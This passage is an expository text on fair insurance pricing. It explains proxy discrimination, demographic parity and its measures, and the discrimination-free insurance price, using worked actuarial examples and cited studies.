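# Insurance premiums under demographic parity: post-processing, in-processing and pre-processing

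## How a premium is set, and why dropping the protected attribute is not enough

Research on fair insurance pricing draws on actuarial science and machine learning to study how insurers can charge people for their risk without charging them for characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, that law or social norms put out of bounds. Actuaries call these characteristics protected attributes. European Union law, for instance, bars insurers from pricing by sex. The obvious way to comply is to delete the attribute from the pricing model, but premiums can still reflect it indirectly because a person's age, postcode or car often gives a fair indication of their sex or ethnicity. Demographic parity is a stricter test, which requires the whole distribution of premiums to be the same in every protected group. How an insurer can meet it depends on how it sets premiums.

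### The pure premium and the sorting of risks

An insurer sells a policy before anyone knows what it will cost. Most policies produce no claim in a given year and a few produce large ones, so the insurer works from an average. Given enough similar and independent policies, the average claim cost per policy settles close to its expected value, which is called the pure premium. The open textbook chapter *Premium Foundations* calculates it as claim frequency times severity, so a car that produces 0.25 claims a year with an average claim of $100 has a pure premium of $25. The insurer then adds expenses and profit. If fixed expenses are $10 per car, and commissions, other variable costs and profit make up 25% of the final premium, the customer pays (25 + 10) / 0.75, or about $46.67. Research on fair pricing mostly deals with the pure premium. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and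 Quan, 2025), for example, studies the pure premium and leaves competition and customer loyalty aside.

So far every policy has carried the same risk, but real policies differ. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand drivers whose expected claim is $200 a year and a thousand whose expected claim is $600, and charges everyone $400. Total premiums equal total expected claims, but each low-risk driver pays $200 more than their expected claim and each high-risk driver pays $200 less. This transfer is called a cross-subsidy. Insurance ordinarily transfers money from people who had no accident to people who did, whereas a cross-subsidy exists in the expected costs, before any accidents happen.

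The arrangement lasts only as long as the low-risk drivers stay. If a rival offers them $250, they will probably leave, the average cost of the remaining drivers will rise to $600, and the premium will have to rise too. This is adverse selection: people use what they know about their own risk when they choose cover, and the insurer loses money as a result. When there are many levels of risk, this can happen repeatedly, with each increase driving out the lowest-risk customers who remain. This is usually called an adverse selection spiral or death spiral (*Loss Data Analytics*, 2018). Assessment societies in the United States failed this way in the nineteenth century after selling life insurance at rates that disregarded age. Adverse selection requires customers who can choose, though, and government-sponsored flood and health schemes commonly charge everyone the same price.

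Insurers therefore sort people by rating factors, which are characteristics associated with higher or lower claims. In the United States, under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005), actuaries should choose characteristics related to expected outcomes but need not establish cause and effect. An insurer can include a postcode in its tariff because claims there are high, whatever the reason. But a factor that merely correlates with claims may do so partly because it correlates with a protected attribute. The Board's proposed revision, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, would keep the rule on causality and ask actuaries to consider the potential for "unintended bias". A task force was still working on it at the end of 2025, according to the Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

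### Two prices and the formula that connects them

Let Y be the claim a policy will produce, X the rating factors and D the protected attribute. Legislators or social norms determine which attributes belong in D rather than X. The actuarial researchers Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich begin their analysis with two prices, both of which most later work has adopted.

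The best-estimate price uses everything:

μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]

This is the expected claim of a person with those rating factors and that protected attribute. Among all prices an insurer could compute from X and D, it has the smallest mean squared error (the average squared gap between price and claim). Using it also means charging different amounts to two people who differ only in D, which is direct discrimination.

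The unawareness price leaves D out:

μ(X) = E[Y | X]

An insurer gets the price without D by fitting the same model to data that omits the column for D. Two people with the same rating factors then pay the same. The prices with and without D both bring in the right total, because each equals the expected claim on average over the portfolio, the policyholders the insurer covers.

An unawareness price ignores the protected attribute but can still depend on it indirectly. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an invented health portfolio that includes 157 smokers, 133 of them women and 24 men. The women who smoke made 32 claims, or 0.241 each, and the men who smoke made 4, or 0.167 each. An insurer that ignores sex divides the 36 claims by the 157 smokers and gets 0.229. This is the average of the women's and men's rates, weighted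 85% and 15% because 85% of the smokers are women. Only 30% of the non-smokers are women, so the price difference between smokers and non-smokers includes a good deal of the difference between women and men. This happens even though the insurer never tries to infer anyone's sex.

The same holds for any model, however simple or complicated. The law of total expectation gives

μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P(D = d | X = x)

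where the sum runs over the possible values d of the protected attribute. In words, the unawareness price for a person with rating factors x is an average of the best-estimate prices for that x, one for each group, and the weight on each group is the probability that someone with those rating factors belongs to it. An accurate model of Y given X reproduces this average whether or not it has ever had access to D. Letting the price depend in this way on what the rating factors reveal about the protected attribute is proxy discrimination.

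The effect changes someone's price only if two conditions hold. The rating factors must predict the protected attribute, so that P(D = d | X = x) differs from the overall share P(D = d) for some policyholders. The protected attribute must also affect the expected claim once the rating factors are known, so that μ(x, d) changes with d. If X does not predict D, the weights are the same for everyone, and the differences between prices reflect nothing about D. If D does not affect the claim given X, the weights average identical numbers and have no effect on the price. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) adds that the conditions must hold for the same policyholders, and that they are then sufficient as well as necessary when D has two values.

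The condition on claims concerns whether expected claims differ between men and women with the same x, not whether men and women cost different amounts on average. If men claimed more only because they drove further, and the insurer knew everyone's mileage, μ(x, d) would not change with d and there would be no proxy discrimination to correct. The 2024 paper gives a similar example using telematics, devices that record how a car is driven. If the recordings capture everything about driving that is associated with sex, knowing a driver's sex does not improve the prediction of claims, and the best-estimate and unawareness prices are the same.

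At the other extreme, the rating factors predict the protected attribute perfectly. All the weight then falls on the person's actual group, so the unawareness price equals the best-estimate price. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Insurance Pricing* that direct and indirect discrimination therefore no longer differ in practice. An insurer tends to move toward this extreme as it adds data about its customers. Its prices get more accurate, and some of the gain may come from recovering the attribute it deleted.

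Deleting the rating factors that act as proxies for the protected attribute, as well as the attribute itself, is a poor remedy, because most of them also predict risk. In some countries a person's native language nearly identifies their ethnicity and has little to do with claims, so an insurer would lose little by dropping it. Diabetes, however, may be more common in some ethnic groups and also directly raises health costs for anyone who has it. An insurer that dropped it would lose information about risk and take on the cross-subsidies that classification was meant to avoid.

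British car insurers may not use a driver's sex to set premiums, but average quotes can still differ between men and women. *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, by the consumer organisation Which?, reported average quotes on one comparison site in the first quarter of 2025 of £1,695 for drivers who chose the title "Mr" and £720 for those who chose "Ms". A second comparison site attributed the gap to occupation, mileage, and claims or conviction history. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that permitted factors differ between the sexes. We can't tell from raw averages how much of the £975 gap reflects those factors' own effect on claims and how much reflects their use as proxies for sex.

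The insurers told the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, that they neither collect data on ethnicity nor use it in pricing. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, matched 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024 to the census by postcode. Premiums and claims were both higher in areas with more residents from minority ethnic backgrounds. In Luton, the gap in premiums was almost £300 before adjustment. After adjustment for the insurers' own expected claims costs, the customer's age, the type of area and features of the policy, it was £28 on a premium of £627.

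This is good evidence that the insurers were not adding much to their estimates of cost for people in these areas. It is weaker evidence about whether postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. An unawareness price is by definition the expected claim given the rating factors, so it matches expected cost whether or not some of the postcode's predictive power comes from ethnicity. To separate the effect of postcode from that of ethnicity, a researcher would need μ(x, d), which requires data on each policyholder's ethnicity that the insurers do not hold.

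### A portfolio in which every price can be computed

Because real data so rarely contain D, the 2024 paper works with an invented portfolio, simple enough that every price has an exact answer. There is one rating factor, age, and one protected attribute, sex. Half the policyholders are women, whose ages follow a normal distribution with mean 35. The other half are men, with mean age 45. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 10. The policies are health insurance, and the expected claim is

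- the policyholder's age,
- plus 20 for women aged 20 to 40, to stand for the costs of pregnancy,
- minus 10 for men.

The actual claim varies around this figure with a variance of 100. The simulated portfolio is unrealistic, because the bell curves for age include some children and a claim can be negative. But both conditions for proxy discrimination hold. Age predicts sex, because the women are younger on average, and sex changes the expected claim at every age.

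Take a policyholder aged 30. The best-estimate price is 30 + 20 = 50 for a woman and 30 − 10 = 20 for a man. For the unawareness price the insurer needs the share of women among 30-year-olds. The two bell curves have the same width and the two groups are the same size, so this share depends only on how far 30 lies from each mean:

P(woman | age 30) = e^(−(30 − 35)²/200) / (e^(−(30 − 35)²/200) + e^(−(30 − 45)²/200)) = 0.731

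The unawareness price for everyone aged 30 is therefore 0.731 × 50 + 0.269 × 20, or about 41.9. Women pay 8.1 less than their expected cost and men pay 21.9 more. The total underpayment equals the total overpayment because there are nearly three women for every man at that age.

If women and men had the same spread of ages, half of the 30-year-olds would be women and the price would be 35 instead of 41.9. The paper's own remedy, the discrimination-free insurance price, starts from this change of weights. The extra 6.9 comes from inferring that a 30-year-old in this portfolio is probably a woman, and 30-year-old men pay it too.

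The same calculation at other ages gives these prices:

| Age | Best estimate, woman | Best estimate, man | Share of women at that age | Unawareness price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 88% | 36.4 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 73% | 41.9 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 45.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 27% | 42.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 12% | 51.2 |

At age 20 the unawareness price is close to the women's best estimate, and at 60 it is close to the men's. An insurer that has deleted sex from its files therefore still charges most young customers roughly as women and most old customers roughly as men. This can favour women. A 60-year-old woman has expected claims of 60 but pays 51.2, because most customers her age are men.

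Leaving out D also makes the price less accurate. The best-estimate price has a mean squared error of 100, all of it random variation in claims that no price can remove. In a simulation with a million policyholders, Lindholm and colleagues found that the unawareness price has a mean squared error of 197.20. The extra 97.2 is the average squared distance between the two prices, so a typical policyholder pays about 10 more or less than their best estimate, compared with an average price of 41.25. Around 87 of the 97.2 comes from people aged 20 to 40. In this group, the costs of women and men differ by 30, and age does not predict sex well enough to make up for leaving it out.

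An insurer that wants premiums independent of sex has to do more than remove sex from the data. Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026) sort the available methods by when they are applied in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*. Pre-processing changes the rating factors before the insurer fits the model, so that they no longer contain information about the protected attribute. In-processing changes the training, for instance by penalising the pricing model whenever a second model can recover the attribute from its output. Post-processing leaves the fitted model as it is and transforms its prices.

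## What demographic parity requires, and how it is measured

Changing the fitted prices, the training and the rating factors are three routes to the same condition. To state it, pick a policyholder at random from the portfolio and let Π be the premium that person pays. The prices satisfy demographic parity if

P(Π ≤ m | D = d) = P(Π ≤ m) for every amount m and every group d.

Demographic parity requires that, for any given amount, the same share of each protected group pays that much or less. This means the premium Π is statistically independent of the protected attribute D, so some papers call the criterion "independence" or "statistical parity". Knowing a customer's premium therefore doesn't help to predict their sex.

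The health portfolio from the last section fails this test under the unawareness price. About 88% of the women pay 44.5 or less, compared with 70% of the men. The average premium is 39.6 for women and 42.8 for men, even though women have higher expected claims (47.5, compared with 35.0 for men). Men pay more on average because the men in the portfolio are older and premiums mostly rise with age.

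If the rating factors taken together are independent of D, every price computed from them satisfies parity. Lindholm and colleagues doubt that insurers can often arrange this. In commercial accident insurance, for example, men and women do different jobs, so an insurer may not be able to build a portfolio with the same mix of jobs for both. The condition is also stronger than necessary, because two factors can each be related to sex while their effects on the price cancel out.

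### Equal distributions and equal averages

Suppose an insurer charges half of its female customers 380 and the other half 420, and charges half of its male customers 200 and the other half 600. Women and men both pay 400 on average, but the prices do not satisfy parity. Half of the men pay 300 or less, while none of the women do, and the other half of the men pay 180 more than the highest price any woman pays. An audit that compared only averages would miss this difference.

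Equal average premiums are a weaker requirement that follows from demographic parity but does not guarantee it. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022) defines demographic parity by the whole distribution and calls the version with equal averages "weak independence". *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Hardy, 2023) also lists weak demographic parity as a separate criterion. Actuarial usage is inconsistent, though. Boonen and colleagues define demographic parity as equal average premiums and say this implies independence, which the example above contradicts. So when an actuarial paper reports that a model achieves demographic parity, it is worth checking which version was tested.

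The confusion between equal averages and equal distributions probably comes from machine learning, where much of the early work on fairness dealt with yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan. A group's average outcome is then its approval rate, and two groups with the same approval rate have the same distribution of outcomes. Premiums can take many values, so two groups can have the same average premium but different distributions of premiums.

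### Criteria that take risk or claims into account

Conditional demographic parity compares only people who share certain permitted characteristics. If age is the permitted characteristic, premiums should have the same distribution for women and men of the same age. In practice, auditors usually compare only the averages, as they do for ordinary parity. The strictness of the criterion depends on which characteristics are permitted. If none are, it is the same as ordinary parity. If every rating factor is permitted, any price that does not use D satisfies it. For example, the unawareness price in the health portfolio satisfies it when we compare people of the same age.

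Sometimes an insurer has good reason to require parity only among customers who share some factor, such as age. Lim and colleagues study long-term policies, where full parity would require the insurer to alter customers' ages in its calculations. They instead use premiums that satisfy parity among people who bought at the same age.

Equalized odds requires Π to be independent of D among people with the same actual claim Y. Predictive parity requires Y to have the same distribution in every group among people who pay the same premium. Both criteria suit a yes-or-no outcome such as loan default better than insurance claims, which are mostly zero and otherwise spread over a continuous range. The motor portfolio that Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* had 41,608 claims in 165,511 policy-years, so at least about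 three-quarters of those years had no claim.

Equalized odds compares the premiums of people with the same claims, which is a serious problem because having no claim in one year is mostly luck and weak evidence of a person's risk. Suppose every claim costs 1,000, and members of one group have a 10% chance of a claim and members of another 20%. Accurate prices are 100 and 200. Most people in both groups have no claim this year, but those in the first group pay 100 and those in the second pay 200, so equalized odds fails although every price equals the expected claim. When claim costs vary, hardly any two claimants have identical amounts, so an auditor has to combine different amounts into bands before comparing people.

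Predictive parity handles that example but fails in others. A 10% chance of a claim of 1,000 and a 1% chance of a claim of 10,000 both give a price of 100. If one group mostly has the first kind of risk and the other mostly the second, the same premium corresponds to different claim distributions in the two groups, which violates the criterion. Lindholm and colleagues think that a single price can rarely contain all the information that matters for predicting claims.

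A weaker version requires only that, among people who pay the same premium, the average claim is the same in every group. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) uses this version, which actuaries can test on data. It suits private insurance well because a premium of 500 then buys the same expected cover in every group.

Even the weak version of predictive parity conflicts with demographic parity. Weak predictive parity requires women and men at each premium level to have the same average claim. Demographic parity requires the same proportion of all women as of all men to be at each level. Both can hold only if women and men have the same average claim overall. The averages in the health portfolio are 47.5 and 35.0, so no premium there can satisfy both.

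### Measures of the gap

Real prices rarely satisfy parity exactly, so researchers and regulators need to measure how far prices are from it. The table applies five measures to the example in which both groups pay 400 on average and to the unawareness price in the health portfolio.

| Measure | Equal averages of 400 | Health portfolio | Value under parity | Does that value prove parity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
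| Ratio of average premiums, women to men | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | No |
| Share of price variance due to group averages | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | No |
| Largest gap between distribution functions | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | Yes |
| Wasserstein distance | 180 | 5.7 | 0 | Yes |
| Maximal correlation | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | Yes |

The ratio of the groups' average premiums is the easiest measure to explain, and auditors often treat 0.80 as the lowest acceptable value. The health portfolio's ratio is well above that. Even when the ratio is 1, the distributions of premiums can still differ between groups.

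The variance share divides the variance of the group averages by the variance of all premiums:

UF = Var(E[Π | D]) / Var(Π)

One measure is the share of price variation that comes from differences between groups, but a value of zero shows only that the groups' average prices are equal. In the motor portfolio, with ethnicity as the protected attribute, Lindholm and colleagues found a share of 0.089 for the best-estimate price and 0.064 for the unawareness price. Among drivers aged about 20, however, the share for the unawareness price was around 0.3, so a low figure for a whole portfolio can hide a large disparity in one part of it.

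The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares whole distributions. It is the largest difference between two groups in G_d(m), the share of group d that pays m or less. In the health portfolio, the largest difference is at the price of 44.5 mentioned earlier, where the shares are 88% and 70%. A value of zero means that the distribution functions agree at every amount, which is demographic parity. The statistic does not measure how far apart the premiums are in money.

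The Wasserstein distance does. Line up the women from the lowest premium to the highest, do the same with the men, and pair people of equal rank. For two groups a and b, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference within the pairs:

W = ( ∫₀¹ (G_a⁻¹(q) − G_b⁻¹(q))² dq )^(1/2)

where G_d⁻¹(q) is the premium at rank q in group d. In the example with equal averages, every pair differs by 180, so the distance is 180. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has the same units as the premium. Because of the squaring, a few large differences can dominate. About three-quarters of the squared distance in the health portfolio comes from the 6% of pairs in which the woman is under 20 and the man is not. She pays less than 19 and he pays at least 35.

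All of this assumes a few distinct groups. When the protected attribute is continuous, such as age, correlation is the natural alternative. The usual correlation coefficient detects only straight-line relationships, however, and it is zero in the example with equal averages. Maximal correlation searches over all transformations f and g of the two variables and keeps the highest correlation r it can reach:

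HGR(Π, D) = max over f, g of r(f(Π), g(D))

In the example, transforming each premium into its distance from 400 gives 20 for every woman and 200 for every man. This distance identifies sex perfectly, so the maximal correlation is 1. The maximal correlation is zero if and only if price and attribute are independent. Nobody can search every function in practice, so it has to be approximated. Grari and colleagues describe several approximations, such as those based on estimated densities or random projections. An estimate near zero may mean only that the method missed the right transformation. Some methods train the pricing model to reduce this estimate.

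Even when parity holds, two samples almost never have identical distributions, so the last three measures usually come out above zero. A statistical test that finds no significant gap does not prove parity either, since the sample may be too small to show a gap. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, therefore assume that the gap is at least as large as the regulator tolerates, and the insurer passes only if the confidence interval for the gap lies wholly within the tolerance. Their tolerances, 5% of the average price (from a draft Colorado rule) and the ratio of 0.80, come from existing guidance. If the interval is too wide to decide either way, the result is "insufficient information".

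Huang and Hooker applied their method to the version of conditional parity that uses averages, with quotes from 34 car insurers for the same hypothetical driver in 923 Illinois zip codes. All 34 insurers failed. Their quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in zip codes with a non-white majority, after adjustment for the state's figures on average losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. This is weak evidence about any one insurer, because the data describe areas, not customers. The industry also disputes that the state's figures capture each insurer's risk. Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration of their method.

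### Should insurers aim for parity?

Much of the disagreement is about solidarity, where low-risk or better-off customers deliberately help pay for others. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) starts from the fact that prices can satisfy more than one of the three criteria (parity, equalized odds and predictive parity) only in special cases, so someone has to choose among them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that predictive parity is the morally appropriate standard in private insurance without solidarity of risk or income. This argument does not carry over to schemes meant to share costs.

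Irish private health insurance is an example of such a scheme. Everyone on the same plan pays the same premium regardless of health, so parity holds within each plan. It could still fail across an insurer's whole portfolio if, say, men and women chose different plans. Boonen and colleagues add that the system depends on a working risk equalisation scheme.

Parity is also simple. An auditor can check it using only premiums and group memberships, without a model of claims, and customers can understand the result. A visible gap between ethnic groups can also damage an insurer's reputation, whatever its cause.

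The main argument against parity is that it ignores real differences in expected claims. Any parity price that covers costs in the health portfolio must average 41.25 for both sexes, so men pay on average 6.25 more than they cost and women 6.25 less. Boonen and colleagues warn that such cross-subsidies may lead to adverse selection. The objection is sound, but it also applies to the unawareness price, under which men already pay 7.8 more than they cost. In this portfolio, parity would therefore shrink the transfer between the sexes.

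Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, consider an insurer that sorts customers into tariff classes and wants the mix of protected groups to be similar in each. They prove that if expected costs take a limited number of levels, the insurer can reduce the difference in mix only to a certain point while still charging everyone their own risk price. To make the classes more alike than that, it has to pool people with different risks, which creates transfers between them.

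Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) take the objection further in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. In their example, the expected claim equals one permitted factor, X₁, and the protected attribute, D, has no effect on claims once the permitted factors are known. Charging X₁ violates parity because X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with D, even though the premium looks uncontroversial. It also fails equalized odds and predictive parity. They conclude that the insurer could then charge only a flat premium.

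That conclusion is too strong. The example has a second permitted factor, X₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with D and affects only the variability of claims. The price X₁ − X₂/9 has a covariance of 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0 with D, so it is independent of D because all the variables are jointly normal. Its average squared gap from the expected claim is about 0.012, against 1 for the flat premium. But customers are charged differently according to X₂, which has nothing to do with their expected claim, purely to cancel a correlation in the portfolio. I think the better objection to parity here is that the insurer would struggle to justify this price to the customer, even though the loss of accuracy is tiny.

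Lindholm and colleagues (2024) conclude that demographic parity is not a reasonable general requirement for insurance portfolios. Parity does not guarantee that a price is free of direct or proxy discrimination, and the adjustments it requires would vary between insurers because their portfolios differ.

They still want insurers to monitor it, because detailed personal data can reflect a group's past disadvantage. Suppose a telematics device records night-time driving, and this explains claims so well that ethnicity adds nothing to the prediction. As in the earlier telematics example, there is no proxy discrimination. But if past barriers in housing and employment have left members of one ethnic group with more night work and longer drives home, night-time driving is part of what belonging to that group involves. A premium based on it passes on the disadvantage. Comparing premiums between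 groups would show the gap, which a check for proxy discrimination would miss.

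## Proxy discrimination and the discrimination-free insurance price

To check a premium for proxy discrimination, an actuary needs a definition that applies to any pricing method. In 2024, Lindholm and colleagues proposed one that compares what the same method would charge in two portfolios. It makes precise the idea of "letting the price depend on what the rating factors reveal."

### The definition

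A pricing method can be written as a rule π(x, P) that takes a customer's rating factors x and a distribution P and returns a premium. P is the joint distribution of claims, rating factors and the protected attribute D among the insurer's customers. The premium depends on P because insurers fit their models to their own customers, so two insurers with the same method can charge the same person different amounts. The customer's own D is not an input, which rules out direct discrimination.

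Now take two portfolios, P and Q, that have

- the same distribution of claims for each combination of x and d,
- the same mix of rating factors,
- the same mix of protected groups.

They can differ only in how X and D occur together. The rule avoids proxy discrimination if, for every such pair, customers pay the same in both:

π(x, P) = π(x, Q)

Unawareness pricing fails this test. In the health portfolio, a 30-year-old pays 41.9 but would pay 35 if women and men had the same age distribution.

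A method can fail the general test and still do no harm in a particular portfolio. Lindholm and colleagues therefore call proxy discrimination "material" only if some of the portfolio's actual customers would pay a different price once X and D were independent. It is not material in the earlier telematics example.

The definition is a form of individual fairness, which holds that similar people in similar circumstances should pay the same. It does not restrict what groups pay on average. Legal definitions of indirect discrimination commonly also require a disadvantage to a protected group, so Lindholm and colleagues noted in 2022 that the law may not require their correction where no protected group is disadvantaged. Lim and colleagues have since adopted the definition for long-term policies.

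### The formula

The unawareness price fails because its weights, P(D = d | X = x), depend on how X and D occur together. The best-estimate prices it averages are the same in P and Q, because claims behave the same way in both. The remedy is to replace the weights with ones that do not depend on x:

μ*(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P*(D = d)

This is the discrimination-free insurance price. It passes the test almost by construction, because the μ(x, d) are equal in the two portfolios, and so are the weights, provided the insurer either fixes them in advance or sets them to the groups' shares of the portfolio. Lindholm and colleagues originally derived the price by imagining a portfolio in which claims arise exactly as in the real one but X and D are independent. The price is the expected claim given X in that portfolio, so it is the most accurate price an insurer could compute from X there, but not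 in the real one.

With equal numbers of women and men, the health portfolio's price is the midpoint of the two best estimates:

μ*(x) = age + 10 (for ages 20 to 40) − 5

| Age | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36.4 | 25.0 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 41.9 | 35.0 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 42.7 | 45.0 | −2.3 |
| 60 | 51.2 | 55.0 | −3.8 |

The last column shows how much of each unawareness price comes from guessing the customer's sex. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) uses a difference of this kind, called "proxy vulnerability", to find the policyholders most affected by proxy effects. Here, those are the youngest customers. A 20-year-old man with expected claims of 10 still pays 25 after the correction, because the price no longer depends on sex in any way.

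The correction reduces accuracy. In the simulation with a million policyholders, the discrimination-free price had a mean squared error of 217.7, compared with 197.2 for the unawareness price. A flat premium of 41.25 for everyone would have an error of about 241, so the discrimination-free price keeps a little over half of the accuracy that the unawareness price gains by using age.

In the smoking example, the correction reduces the apparent effect of smoking. An insurer that ignores sex expects 0.229 claims from a smoker and 0.176 from a non-smoker. Weighting the rates for women and men by their shares of the whole portfolio, which is 44.8% women, changes these figures to 0.200 and 0.184. The difference falls from 0.053 to 0.016 because most of it reflected the high share of women among smokers. If smokers were mostly men, who have fewer claims in this example, the unawareness price would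 understate the effect of smoking, and the discrimination-free price would show a larger one.

### The choice of weights and the shortfall

The formula does not specify P*. Every 30-year-old would pay 50 if all the weight were on women, 20 if it were all on men, and something in between for any other weights. *Insurance pricing discrimination causality and fairness* (2023) recommends the groups' shares of the portfolio as the natural choice, and *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) agrees but allows other weights where there is a reason for them.

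Discrimination-free premiums may not add up to the expected claims. In the health portfolio, the discrimination-free price averages 39.6 and expected claims average 41.25, so the insurer loses about 1.6 per policy. The loss arises because the price includes half of the pregnancy costs for everyone aged 20 to 40, as though half of these customers were women, when about 67% are. If sex changed the expected claim by the same amount at every age, weighting by the portfolio's shares of men and women would leave no shortfall. The smoking example also has a shortfall, with total premiums covering 110.77 claims against 112 observed.

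Lindholm and colleagues point out that this shortfall need not matter to an insurer that uses the model only to set relative prices and fixes the overall level separately. Where it does matter, they offer three corrections. The insurer can add the same amount to every premium, raise every premium by the same percentage, or change P* until the total is right. In the smoking example, raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3% removes the shortfall. The health portfolio needs a weight of 58.4%.

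| Correction | Price at age 30 | Price at age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Same amount added | 36.6 | 46.6 |
| Same percentage added | 36.4 | 46.8 |
| New weights | 37.5 | 45.8 |

Changing the weights puts more of the shortfall on 30-year-olds, because expected claims differ between the sexes by 30 at that age and by 10 at age 50. With two groups, only one pair of weights closes the gap, but with more groups there are usually many possible sets. Lindholm and colleagues choose the set closest to the portfolio shares in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each group's weight is then its share multiplied by exp(β·ζ(d)), rescaled so that the weights add up to one. Here ζ(d) is the average premium if the insurer charged everyone as a member of group d, and β is the number that closes the gap.

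Strictly speaking, all three corrections break the 2024 definition, because the size of the shortfall depends on how age and sex occur together. In the portfolio where women and men have the same age distribution, there is no shortfall and a 30-year-old would pay 35. In this portfolio, the same customer would pay 36.6, 36.4 or 37.5, depending on the correction. Adding the same amount for everyone seems harmless, since an amount that doesn't vary with x can't depend on a guess about the customer's sex. The other two corrections vary with x, but they use the same weights for every customer.

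Sometimes the discrimination-free price doesn't exist. Suppose one rating factor is the type of school a customer attended and one of its values is a girls' college. No man has that value, so the insurer has no estimate of μ(x, man) for those customers. It could put all the weight on women, but if the portfolio also contains graduates of a boys' college, no choice of weights works. The insurer then has to drop the factor or make an assumption its data can't confirm, such as that the difference between women and men is the same for every type of school.

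### Estimating the price

To estimate the price directly, the insurer fits a model of claims that includes D, then averages its predictions over the groups using the chosen weights. Any regression model can be used, from a linear one to a neural network. If the fitted model is inaccurate, the resulting price may be far from the true μ*(x), but it still doesn't depend on any inference about D. Estimates are likely to be worst for combinations of x and d with few customers.

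Lindholm and colleagues later showed that an insurer can skip the model that includes D. It fits a model μ̂(x) to the rating factors alone by minimising a weighted squared error:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ P(D = dᵢ) / P(D = dᵢ | X = xᵢ) ] · (yᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ))²

People whose group is rare among customers with the same rating factors get a large weight. Among 30-year-olds in the health portfolio, 73.1% are women, so each woman gets a weight of 0.5/0.731 = 0.68 and each man 0.5/0.269 = 1.86. After weighting, women and men count equally, so the average claim is (50 + 20)/2 = 35, which is the discrimination-free price.

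This is an in-processing method, whereas averaging the predictions afterwards is post-processing. It still needs good estimates of P(D | X), from a sample that represents the customers, or it may introduce a new bias. It also becomes unstable where one group is rare. At age 70, only 4.7% of the health portfolio's customers are women, so each gets a weight of about 10.5, and a few unusual claims could change the price for everyone of that age. The multi-task network paper covers the case where the insurer knows D for only some customers.

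### A causal reading

The formula also has an interpretation in causal inference, the study of what would happen if someone changed one variable and left the rest alone. Suppose that sex affects smoking, that sex affects health directly, and that smoking affects health. In symbols, D affects X, and both affect Y. The joint distribution then factorises as

p(y, x, d) = p(y | x, d) · p(x | d) · p(d)

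Now imagine an intervention that sets everyone's smoking status to x, whatever their sex. Causal researchers write this as do(X = x). It removes the influence of D on X, so the factor p(x | d) drops out, and averaging over d gives

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P(D = d)

This is the discrimination-free price with portfolio shares as the weights. Ordinary conditioning on smoking status would also change the mix of women and men, because the proportion of women differs between smokers and non-smokers.

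The result holds only if no unmeasured characteristic affects both the rating factors and the claims. Lindholm and colleagues found the assumptions reasonable for insurance in 2022. Two years later they were more doubtful, since an insurer can't observe, for example, a driver's state of mind. They also noted that many links between X and D come from who buys the policies. In the health portfolio, for example, women are younger than men because of the mix of customers, and sex has no causal effect on age. The claim that the formula removes proxy discrimination needs no causal assumptions, so none of this affects it.

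Hardy, Carlos Araiza Iturria and Paul Marriott use the causal picture to decide when an insurer should apply the formula. They generally prefer it to the unawareness price when D is a confounder, meaning that D affects both the rating factors and the claims. They also prefer it when it reduces a historic disadvantage. If D has no direct effect on claims, the two prices should in principle be equal, but errors in the data can make them differ. Suppose that men drive further than women, only distance matters for claims, and the insurer records distance in broad bands. Men will still drive further within each band, so sex will appear to affect claims. Applying the formula would then remove a real difference in risk, so Hardy and her co-authors would keep the unawareness price.

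They also give an example in which the formula overcharges one group. A low credit score indicates careless behaviour in group a but is uninformative in group b. If a low score adds 100 to the expected claim in group a and the groups are equal in size, everyone with a low score pays 50 extra, including members of group b. The example is sound, but the unawareness price has the same defect with different weights, because any price that leaves out D has to average over people for whom the same rating factor predicts different claims.

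Araiza Iturria's doctoral thesis, *Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, works through one health policy and two car policies and concludes that whether to use the formula should depend on the risk factors and the social context. The formula itself takes no account of that context. In the smoking example, swapping the labels "woman" and "man" would produce the same correction in favour of the other sex.

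Drawing the causal graph is the difficult part, because it involves subjective judgement and a motor insurer typically uses more than 50 rating factors. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) nevertheless uses causal graphs to define direct and indirect discrimination, and sorts fair-pricing methods into five families. The discrimination-free price belongs to the "aware" family, whose premiums control for the protected attribute. Premiums in the "corrective" family have similar distributions in every group.

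### Zero sensitivity as a rival definition

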